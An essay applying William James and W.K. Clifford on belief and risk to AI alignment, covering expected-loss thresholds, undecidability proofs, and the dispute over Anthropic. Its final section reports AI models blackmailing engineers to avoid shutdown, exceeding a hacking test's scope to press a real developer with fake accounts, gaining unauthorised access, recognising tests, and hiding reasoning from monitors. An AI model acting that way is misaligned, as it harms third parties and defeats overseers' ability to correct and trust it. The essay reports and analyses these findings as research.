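Philosophers discuss such cases as problems of inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel. A conclusion that goes beyond the evidence may be false, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that we should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Magnus thinks James had already made this argument when he set the duty to believe truths against the duty to avoid errors, although James didn't apply it to science.

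Let *p* be a person's credence in a claim. Let *E* be the loss from believing the claim if it is false, and *M* the loss from not believing it if it is true. Assume there is no loss from being right.

If she believes the claim, she loses *E* with probability 1 − *p*, so her average loss is (1 − *p*)*E*. If she doesn't believe it, she loses *M* with probability *p*, so her average loss is *pM*. Believing is the better risk when

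(1 − *p*)*E* < *pM*.

Adding *pE* to both sides gives *E* < *p*(*E* + *M*), so belief is worth its risk when

*p* > *E*/(*E* + *M*).

The losses in the following table are invented. The researcher would waste a few years if she wrongly believed alignment was tractable, but she would miss the chance to make a larger contribution if she wrongly stayed out. The developer would endanger other people's lives if he wrongly believed his system was aligned, and would delay a useful product if he wrongly doubted it.

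| Who relies on the claim | *E* | *M* | Threshold | Is a credence of 0.6 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher risking some of her own years | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | Yes |
| A developer risking other people's lives | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | No |

The researcher and the developer could agree about all the evidence and both have a credence of 0.6, yet she would be right to go ahead and he would be right to stop. Richard Pettigrew's *Jamesian epistemology formalised* gives a fuller mathematical treatment of the balance between truth and error, covering credences as well as full belief.

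The result doesn't depend much on the exact losses assigned to each error. With a credence of 0.6, the developer can go ahead only if he thinks a false belief is less than one and a half times as bad as a missed truth. Someone who accepts Amodei's point about medicine might think delay is ten times as bad as the table assumes, but that lowers the required credence only to about 0.91.

The researcher's threshold is strange as a threshold for belief. At a credence of 0.3, she would believe that alignment will succeed in time while thinking failure more than twice as likely. And if the same values of *E* and *M* apply to the opposite claim, then a credence of 0.6 in success leaves 0.4 for failure. Both pass the threshold, so she could believe both that alignment will succeed and that it will fail. Requiring *E* to be at least as large as *M* would avoid this by keeping the threshold at one half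 or above. But it seems better to treat the calculation as a guide to what a person should rely on for a given purpose, since few people would think it strange to spend two years on a project with a 30% chance of achieving something important.

If the researcher also sits on the committee that approves new models for release, Bratman's account of acceptance allows her to rely on a claim in the laboratory but not in the committee. A belief she could act on for every purpose would have to pass the strictest threshold, which here is 0.99.

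The calculation also brings Clifford and James closer together. Berker points out that Clifford asked for sufficient evidence, not conclusive evidence, so it is unfair to portray him as refusing any risk of error. Clifford could say that the evidence is sufficient once a person's credence passes the threshold, though he would want to raise *E* to include the credulity he thought such beliefs spread. Berker criticizes him for counting the harms of believing but not its benefits or the harms of the alternatives. Some of those belong in *M*, and once we include them, caution won't always be the better choice.

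### Whose risk does James have in mind?

James repeatedly describes the risk as the believer's own. He refuses to imitate the scientist's caution in matters of religion because his own stake is important enough to give him "the right to choose my own form of risk". Later he says we may believe "at our own risk" any hypothesis that is live enough to tempt us. He ends the essay by quoting Fitzjames Stephen, who says of a man who chooses wrongly, "so much the worse for him".

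It isn't clear that James meant these phrases as a restriction. His formal statement of the thesis includes no condition about other people, and "at our own risk" might mean only that nobody guarantees the result, as in "swim at your own risk". One of his own examples also depends on permission to put someone else at risk. He admires the suitor who wins a woman's heart by insisting that she must love him, but such a man risks her peace as well as his own pride. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse, two philosophers who defend Clifford, find this "more than a little slimy", and Magnus concedes that a stalker could defend himself in the same way.

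However, James's reason for the right to choose one's own form of risk does suggest a restriction. He bases the right on the size of his own stake. A person's large stake in her own career or salvation explains why others shouldn't choose for her, but not why she may choose for them. His plea for tolerance, that believers and doubters not veto one another, has the same limit. It is a good rule for people who aren't affected by each other's beliefs. If one person's faith endangers another, the second person also has a stake and so, by James's reasoning, the same right.

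Clifford would say that no belief is so private that only the believer bears its risk. In a passage that James quotes, he compares belief on insufficient evidence to a plague, which may infect one person and then spread through the town. His shipowner's belief plainly put other people at risk. In another of his examples, islanders rashly accuse some of their neighbours of using unfair means to promote their religion, damaging the neighbours' reputations. James could condemn the shipowner and the accusers without accepting that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence, because in both cases the belief endangered or harmed someone else.

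But he would need to separate belief from action more sharply than he does. He says in a footnote that to forbid a belief is also to forbid acting on it. If so, Marshall's colleagues could not have tolerated his belief while refusing to let him treat patients on the basis of it, but they did. Magnus uses this case to answer Clifford's fear that credulity spreads. The other doctors let Marshall disagree with them without becoming more credulous. An AI company's staff could similarly believe whatever they like about alignment while people outside the company have a say in what it builds.

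People put at risk by a decision still need a say in it when the person deciding shares the danger. Unlike Clifford's shipowner, who stayed on land, the head of an AI company would die along with everyone else in the worst case, which is some evidence that he is sincere. But a bus driver who speeds along a mountain road is in as much danger as his passengers, and they can still reasonably tell him to slow down.

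A reasonable limit on James's permission would be that people who decide for others can't defend the decision by appealing to their own hopes. A rule against ever putting others at risk wouldn't work, because some decisions do so whichever way they go. A government that halts AI may delay a cure, and one that doesn't may allow a catastrophe. Judges are the clearest example in James's essay of people who decide for others, and he expects them to use the best evidence they can get at the time.

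### The dispute over Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short attack on the company called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

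The signatories disagree about how hard alignment is. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. So the statement can't rest on a shared estimate of the chance of success. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, came closer to naming a shared objection. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), he said that the signatories agree on very little but all recognise how dangerous a company becomes once it has persuaded itself that its dominance serves everyone. This resembles Clifford's complaint about the shipowner, who talked himself into a belief that suited him. The statement contains no evidence that Anthropic's leaders formed their views in that way.

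Anthropic's founders and employees have a large financial interest in believing that they can build powerful AI safely. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each of the seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in total. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that are bad for business, its share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks and that its safeguards might prove inadequate. Anyone alarmed by this could decline to buy the shares but would still be exposed to the risk.

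Anthropic defends itself by arguing that staying out would be dangerous too. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. In his September essay, Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He also says recent progress has convinced him that developers must slow down. When the company's shares began trading, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control.

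If rivals would build dangerous systems anyway, Anthropic should count only the danger it adds. Suppose nine tenths of the danger would exist without it. In the invented example, *E* falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold falls to about 0.91, which is still well above 0.6. But Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that a careful developer at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. If that is true, its absence would put other people at risk. Many of its critics believe the reverse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

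Every developer can point to the others in this way, and if all do, they may all go ahead with something each would rather not do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the competition a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad. A government is better placed here than any company, because it can also change what the competitors do.

Competition also helps to explain why Anthropic dropped a safety commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in binding the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) adds that the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge,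 so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic says it added the safeguards despite such uncertainty, and that one company might be unable to carry out some of the old policy's strictest measures.

These difficulties are real, but outsiders most need a promise when they arise. A company that sets its threshold beforehand can't easily lower it when the evidence is unclear and a rival is ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and submits it to outside reviewers in certain circumstances. The reports let other people see the company's reasoning but don't give them the power to stop the company.

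In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) responds to talk of gambling by arguing that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so it is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But if Amodei is right that people's choices change the odds, it matters even more who makes them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he warns about.

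Amodei promises to wait until he is confident, without specifying how much confidence is enough or whether anyone outside the company must share it. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies a credence in survival below 0.9. That would fail the developer's threshold in the invented example, although his estimate is about AI in general, not Anthropic's next model. The November essay does propose laws that would give outsiders a larger role, including testing and auditing requirements and a speed limit on self-improvement. If a government could enforce them, they would protect the public much as the rules of clinical practice protected Marshall's patients, with a similar drawback if the developers turned out to be right.

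## Is the difficulty of alignment the kind of question evidence cannot decide?

James permits belief without sufficient evidence only for an option that "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds", since nobody needs his permission when evidence can settle the question. Whether alignment meets this condition depends on what "cannot" means. It could mean that no evidence could ever settle the question, that the evidence won't arrive before a person has to act, or that only people who already believe will get it.

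### What James's essay supports

The words "by its nature" support the first meaning, since a question left open only by unfinished experiments isn't open by its nature. James's remarks about morality also fit this meaning. He says that we can learn from science what exists but not what is good, and that logic can neither prove nor refute moral scepticism.

Other passages support the second meaning. James says nobody can "yet" verify the central claim of religion scientifically, and he imagines the evidence for it being "still insufficient". He also asks whether people can always wait "with impunity" for decisive evidence. These would be odd things to say about a question that evidence could never settle.

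Williams and Saunders, in *Practical Grounds for Belief*, contrast James with Immanuel Kant, who placed God beyond all possible experience, where nothing we experience could count for or against God's existence. James found it incredible that God's existence should make no difference to any particular experience. In an 1882 essay, he equated faith with a working hypothesis and said that people can refute some hypotheses in five minutes, while others may "defy ages". Williams and Saunders conclude that James lets people adopt a religious belief without evidence but expects them to revise it if evidence comes later.

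Jordan's more generous reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which requires only a present lack of evidence, seems right. James objects to waiting because a person may lose a truth and the good that comes with it, and she loses them just as surely if the evidence comes too late as if it never comes.

But Jordan's condition is slightly too easy to meet. Suppose a researcher has no good evidence today, but a decisive experiment will finish in March and she doesn't have to decide until June. Her case meets the condition, yet James would tell her to wait, since she loses nothing important by waiting. The second reading should therefore require that the evidence won't arrive before a decision is due, not just that it hasn't arrived yet.

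### Could any evidence settle it?

The solvability claim, that a feasible method exists, is easier to establish than to refute, because a single working method would establish it. Repeated failures can make success less likely, but they don't rule it out, just as the failed flying machines of the nineteenth century didn't show that powered flight was impossible. Refuting the claim would take a proof that no method could work.

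People would also have to recognise a working method when they saw one. A system that only pretends to share its designers' aims might behave exactly like one that does share them until it has a chance to act differently. Its internal workings might still reveal the difference, and researchers can at least partly examine those. So the evidence may be hard but not impossible to get.

The claim that people will solve alignment in time has a deadline, so events will settle it. If people align very capable systems by then, their descendants will be in a good position to know. If they fail, there may be nobody left to record the answer, but evidence of the failure would still have existed.

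The contribution claim comes closest to the strict reading. Whether a researcher's work raises the chance of success depends on what would have happened without her, which nobody can observe. A doctor can't observe whether a single patient would have recovered without a drug either, but the doctor can consult trials on thousands of other patients. Nobody can repeat the transition to superhuman AI thousands of times, with and without a particular researcher. The researcher can still find out whether developers adopted her method and whether another team was about to publish it. That may be enough to show that she helped, but nobody will be able to measure how much.

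### What "undecidable" means

Some papers on AI safety prove that alignment is undecidable. In computer science, a class of questions is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every question in it correctly, so these proofs may not support the strict reading as directly as they seem to.

Alan Turing's example is whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist.

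Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One such property is never sending a certain forbidden command. Given any program P, a programmer can write a second program that runs P with its outputs blocked and sends the forbidden command if and only if P stops. A perfect checker for forbidden commands would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

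*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that can carry out any computation. Alignment concerns what a system does, so it is the kind of property the theorem covers. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also conclude that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

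Großmann collects these and similar results in his argument that alignment is not solvable. Some concern more limited systems, for which a general procedure exists but may be far too slow:

| What someone wants to check | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| A simple property of a neural network built from ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron | NP-complete | Nobody knows a fast procedure that handles every case |
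| Whether a very flexible AI system meets a stringent safety requirement | coNP-complete | One dangerous input proves a system unsafe, but nobody knows how to give a short proof of safety for every safe system |
| Whether a system obeys a rule about the order of events | PSPACE-complete | At least as hard as the two cases above |
| A simple property of an idealised transformer | EXPSPACE-complete | The hardest cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem |
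| A non-trivial alignment property of a system that can run any program | Undecidable | No procedure handles every case |

### Why alignment may still be knowable

All these results are about the hardest cases. Großmann himself says they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can tell that it will never send the forbidden command. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers only need to check the programs they intend to use. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have.

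Melo and colleagues suggest that engineers could avoid the problem by proving that a finite set of operations is aligned, then combining those operations into an endless variety of provably aligned systems. Melo and colleagues would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps, which removes the difficulty that Turing found. But developers train today's models rather than assemble them from proven parts, and systems built from such parts might be much less capable.

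"Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, also relies on verification. It would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to quantify how safe a system is. Großmann objects that the guarantee would be only as good as the specification and the model of the world, and that an accurate model is a lot to assume in a changing environment. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't show that a system's alignment is unknowable.

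*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which is closer to what the strict reading requires because it concerns individual statements. In any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, some true statements can't be proved, including some that say a particular program will never stop. An AI system might therefore be aligned even though its engineers couldn't prove it within their chosen framework. But a stronger framework might allow the proof, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a system anyone wants to build is one of these unprovable cases.

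Proof isn't the only intellectual ground for belief. People have good reason to trust bridges and medicines that nobody has verified under every possible condition. Suppose an AI system fails in a fraction *f* of the situations it meets, and testers try it in *n* situations drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*f*. Three million tests without a failure would be good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

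That reasoning fails if the system later meets unfamiliar situations, or if it behaves well because it recognises a test. Großmann also cites a proof by Ayushi Agarwal that finitely many observations cannot generally certify an alignment property over unlimited inputs. This matters a great deal to a developer who needs near-certainty before releasing a system. But testers can learn that one system is probably safer than another, and a single bad enough failure can show that a system is unsafe.

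### A proof of impossibility would be evidence

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. If a sound proof showed that no feasible method could align very capable AI, the solvability claim would be false, and nobody could appeal to James to justify believing it. An optimist therefore can't use impossibility proofs to show that evidence cannot decide the question, because a successful proof would decide it against her.

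Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules a system should follow, so they teach it by example. Yao's central argument is that safety requires examples that cover each rule completely, and that nobody could supply those without already knowing the whole rule. But machine learning routinely masters tasks that people can't fully specify, so teaching by example doesn't always require complete coverage. Children also learn to recognise dogs without seeing every breed. Yao's argument gives a good reason to doubt that examples can guarantee perfect behaviour, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible.

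Yao adds five mathematical arguments. One is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so finding one is like trying to hit an infinitely thin target. But whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, and they are easy to find. Measure zero makes a random search hopeless, but training is a directed search.

Another of the five is the coNP-completeness result in the table, which assumes that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that no possible input would lead it to cause catastrophic harm. Yao says the difficulty persists when the requirement allows a small margin of error, but the analysis still concerns the worst case. Yao also lists inventing new safety methods as one way forward, which leaves room for the solvability claim.

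These results are evidence about alignment. They give us reason to doubt that anyone will find a test that certifies every system, which makes alignment look less tractable if we define success as requiring such a test. They are weaker evidence if we define success more modestly, such as keeping a particular kind of system's failure rate below an agreed level.

### Evidence that comes too late

On the second reading, a question is open if the evidence won't arrive before a person has to act. In *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe*, Jackman finds this idea in James's remark that it would be surprising if the truth were perfectly adjusted to our needs. We have no reason to expect that we can already answer every urgent practical question.

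Jackman gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, a young Frenchman must choose between joining the Resistance and staying on the farm to look after his mother. He can't tell which would turn out better, and he can't put off the choice until he knows, since refusing to choose means staying.

The timely-success claim fits this reading well. Conclusive evidence for it would come only after very capable systems had been running safely for some time, when it would be too late for anyone's decision to affect the outcome. Evidence about a researcher's contribution also comes mostly after she has done the work. The timing of evidence for the solvability claim is harder to predict, since someone might discover a convincing method next year or not for decades. A student choosing a career in 2026 can't count on having conclusive evidence for any of the three claims.

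But she can choose without believing any of them. Jackman replies on James's behalf that a person who acts irrevocably does more than try out a working hypothesis. Someone who leaps across a gorge can't revise the hypothesis halfway over, and James says that a willingness to act irrevocably is, in practice, belief. But Jackman concedes in a note that this may be the weakest part of James's argument, because in a crisis people may act irrevocably without believing. Sartre's young man, for example, could join the Resistance and never be sure that he had done the right thing.

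The second reading also works best for questions on which no evidence arrives before the decision. Some evidence about alignment arrives all the time, because developers test each generation of models before they build the next, but conclusive evidence may come too late.

### Evidence open only to believers

James's third idea is that the evidence for a religious claim might stay hidden from anyone who isn't willing to believe it first. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jordan calls claims "restricted propositions" if their evidence is available only to those who already believe them. Clifford's rule forbids belief without evidence, so a person who followed it could never get the evidence for these claims.

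James called it irrational to follow a rule that shuts us out of real truths. Allen Wood objected that any rule of belief might do that. Jordan answers that James had in mind both restricted propositions and truths that depend on someone's believing them. James's examples of friendship and social trust are meant to show that such truths exist.

Jordan's reply is a good defence against Wood's objection as it stands, but a narrower version of the objection survives. Suppose the public evidence leans against a restricted proposition that is true. James tells people to go with the evidence, so they won't believe the proposition and will never see the further evidence that would have changed their minds. So his rule, like Clifford's, shuts people out of some restricted truths. James would have to argue that Clifford's rule shuts out too many, and whether it does depends on how many falsehoods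 people would have to believe in order to reach the rest. For example, if ten incompatible religions each promise evidence to their followers, at least nine of them are false.

Ellen Suckiel also questions how anyone could know, before believing, that belief must come first in their case. Jackman answers that they don't need to know, because the mere possibility makes extreme caution a bad general policy. Such caution could block the inquiry it is supposed to protect. But the mere possibility is a poor reason to hold any particular belief, since for all we know belief might have to come first for almost any claim. With alignment we don't have to rely on that possibility, because we can look at how people get the evidence.

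### Believers, or people willing to look?

According to Jackman, James thought that in science faith sometimes has to come before evidence. Scientists felt that nature must follow simple logical and mathematical patterns, and this conviction often led them to the evidence that it does. Alignment research could need faith in a similar way. If everyone thinks a method is hopeless, nobody will work on it for two years, and the evidence that it works may never appear.

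This is a good reason for the field to include people with high hopes for different methods, though, as with James's chemist, trying a method doesn't require conviction. Even if only a believer would have run the first experiment, anyone can learn from the results, including people who expected it to fail. Religion, as James describes it, is different, because each person has to make the gods' acquaintance for herself.

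Disbelief can lead to evidence too. Someone convinced that a safety monitor is flawed may keep attacking it long after its designers are satisfied. If a researcher is entitled to believe in a method because her enthusiasm leads to evidence, her critic is entitled to disbelieve in it for the same reason.

Jackman points out that the passengers on Clifford's ship would still have drowned if the owner had merely adopted the ship's safety as a working hypothesis and then avoided inspecting it. The owner would have discovered the danger if he had inspected the ship because lives were at stake, even while believing it was safe. Jackman is defending belief against the charge that it makes people intellectually lazy, but his example also suggests that the inspection matters more than the belief.

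Another version of James's idea is that everyone can see the evidence but only some people can judge it properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Wainwright places James in an old Christian tradition which holds that assessing the evidence for God takes the right moral and spiritual qualities. Alignment researchers also sometimes think that their opponents lack the background to judge the evidence. But they usually mean experience with AI models or familiarity with certain arguments, and a person can acquire both without first believing that alignment will succeed.

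Testing a belief by acting on it can also be dangerous. In the 1882 passage that Williams and Saunders quote, James describes a person who acts as if a theory were true and "expects the result to disappoint him if his assumption is false". That is a sensible way to test a method on a small model in a laboratory, but if the theory is that a system more capable than people is aligned, the disappointing result could be a catastrophe. James also thought that testing religious beliefs would take the cooperation of many generations, and people may not have that long to learn from their mistakes about AI.

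### When the evidence leans one way

James's permission to believe ends when the evidence settles the question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two standards for how strong that evidence must be. It defines a question as open when neither evidence nor arguments "conclusively decide the issue", but later says that a person must abide by the evidence as soon as it favors one side on balance.

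If only conclusive evidence closes a question, a person could believe in timely success even if the evidence made failure 90% likely. Richard Gale and Stephen Nathanson read James as allowing people to hold beneficial beliefs against the evidence. Williams and Saunders think this would be disastrous for his position, and they say James vehemently denied it. His views about certainty also count against requiring conclusive evidence. He thinks we have no infallible sign that we have reached the truth, so if only certainty could close a question, nearly every question would be open and his condition would exclude almost nothing.

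Preponderance is the better standard, but James's permission would rarely apply if we used exact credences. At a credence of 0.4 in timely success, the evidence favours failure, and at 0.6 it favours success, so the permission would cover only someone at exactly 0.5. In practice, the evidence may support a range of credences. If a researcher could reasonably defend anything from 0.3 to 0.7, her evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. If she could defend only credences from 0.1 to 0.3, it clearly favours failure, though it falls far short of proof.

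Several weak pieces of evidence can together clearly favor one answer. Suppose a researcher starts with a credence of 0.5 that alignment is tractable and then learns of three independent findings, each twice as likely if it is tractable as if it isn't. Her odds double with each finding, from 1:1 to 8:1, which gives a credence of about 0.89. But if all three findings came from similar tests on the same model, together they might be worth little more than one, and her credence should be closer to 2/3. To show that the question is open, she therefore has to weigh all the evidence and ask how much of it is independent, not just point out that nobody has proved anything.

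James also says that the freedom to believe covers only options that "the intellect of the individual cannot by itself resolve". A student doesn't meet this condition just because she hasn't read the research, since she can read it or ask people who have. If most of them lean the same way for reasons she can follow, the evidence leans that way for her too. If they have studied the same evidence carefully and still disagree, she has better grounds for calling the question open.

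## What does the evidence so far show about the difficulty of alignment?

In 2025 and 2026, developers found ways to train models to behave well in situations unlike those in the training data. They also saw newer models take forbidden actions that affected real people, and found those models harder to monitor. Whether the tractability of alignment is still an open question depends on how much weight each finding deserves and how far it applies to much more capable models.

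### Training that carries over

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas where they could achieve a goal by doing something unethical. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, including Hubinger and Leike, investigated why Anthropic's Claude models did this and how to stop it. All of these researchers work at Anthropic.

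They attribute this to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model was using software tools and acting on its own. Without relevant training, it seems to have treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often when the scenario called it Claude than when it gave it another name.

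Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of data are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
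| Similar dilemmas, in which the model also reasons well about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. When the researchers left out that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

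In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about situations as ordinary as a difficult conversation. Gains of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Developers can't anticipate every situation an AI system will face, so alignment depends on training that carries over to new ones. Training on the advice data did carry over, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did, so its blackmail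 score alone would have been misleading.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. The company has used the methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at larger scales. They also say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

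Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment in a statement of research plans, with no rates to compare with those of Kutasov and colleagues, but the two accounts are compatible. Some training carries over to new contexts, but developers can't yet reliably predict which training will.

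Progress on alignment may speed up if AI systems can do the research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained other models without human help. For all 10 kinds of alignment failure it worked on, such as violating people's privacy, Claude improved the models' scores on public benchmarks without making them less capable. This is encouraging for Leike's favoured plan of handing alignment research to trusted models. But Claude was trying to improve those scores, and the blackmail experiments show that a score can improve while the wider problem remains. Anthropic also notes that measuring the success of alignment research is much harder than counting common failures.

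### Misbehaviour that reached real people

Most of the failures reported in 2025 took place in fictional scenarios, but some of those in 2026 had real effects. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

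The rate of nine in 43, about a fifth, shows that the training of the time didn't reliably keep a capable model within limits when it was pursuing a difficult goal. It isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few people ask it to break into anything.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models were more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The result is good evidence that developers can fix such problems if training had improved, but hardly any evidence if the models had only become better at spotting tests. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues that makes the second explanation a serious one. They trained models on texts describing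 how evaluators test AI systems, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, apparently just because they had learned about tests.

Anthropic had also found four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target may be obeying its instructions, so these models were less at fault. That excuse does not apply to an agent in a separate incident, involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face. Großmann quotes the agent's reasoning from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agent noted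 that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for other cases like its own four and found none as serious. That is reassuring, but less so than the total suggests. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. In most of the others, the model probably had no chance to attack anything real, so its good behaviour there is not evidence of restraint. An earlier and much smaller search had missed the group of transcripts that contained the fourth case.

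### Low risk for the wrong reason

An AI system might be unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it isn't inclined to, because people would stop it, or because it isn't capable enough. Only the first reason would show that alignment is going well.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026 in a report for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed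 publication of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

On METR's reasoning, the risk in July was low because AI capabilities were limited, so the low risk is poor evidence that alignment is tractable and will last only as long as those limits do.

METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, which dealt with the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's own descriptions of misalignment risk have also changed. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models "very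 low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company was calling misalignment risk low. This change in wording is slight evidence that capabilities are growing somewhat faster than the company's grounds for confidence.

### Oversight is getting harder

A common safeguard for AI agents is to have another AI model review their actions and written reasoning, and block anything harmful. AISI warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken unless people acted to preserve it. By December it had tested newer models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Broadly, recent models can do more of their difficult thinking without writing it down, and they have more control over what their written reasoning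 reveals.

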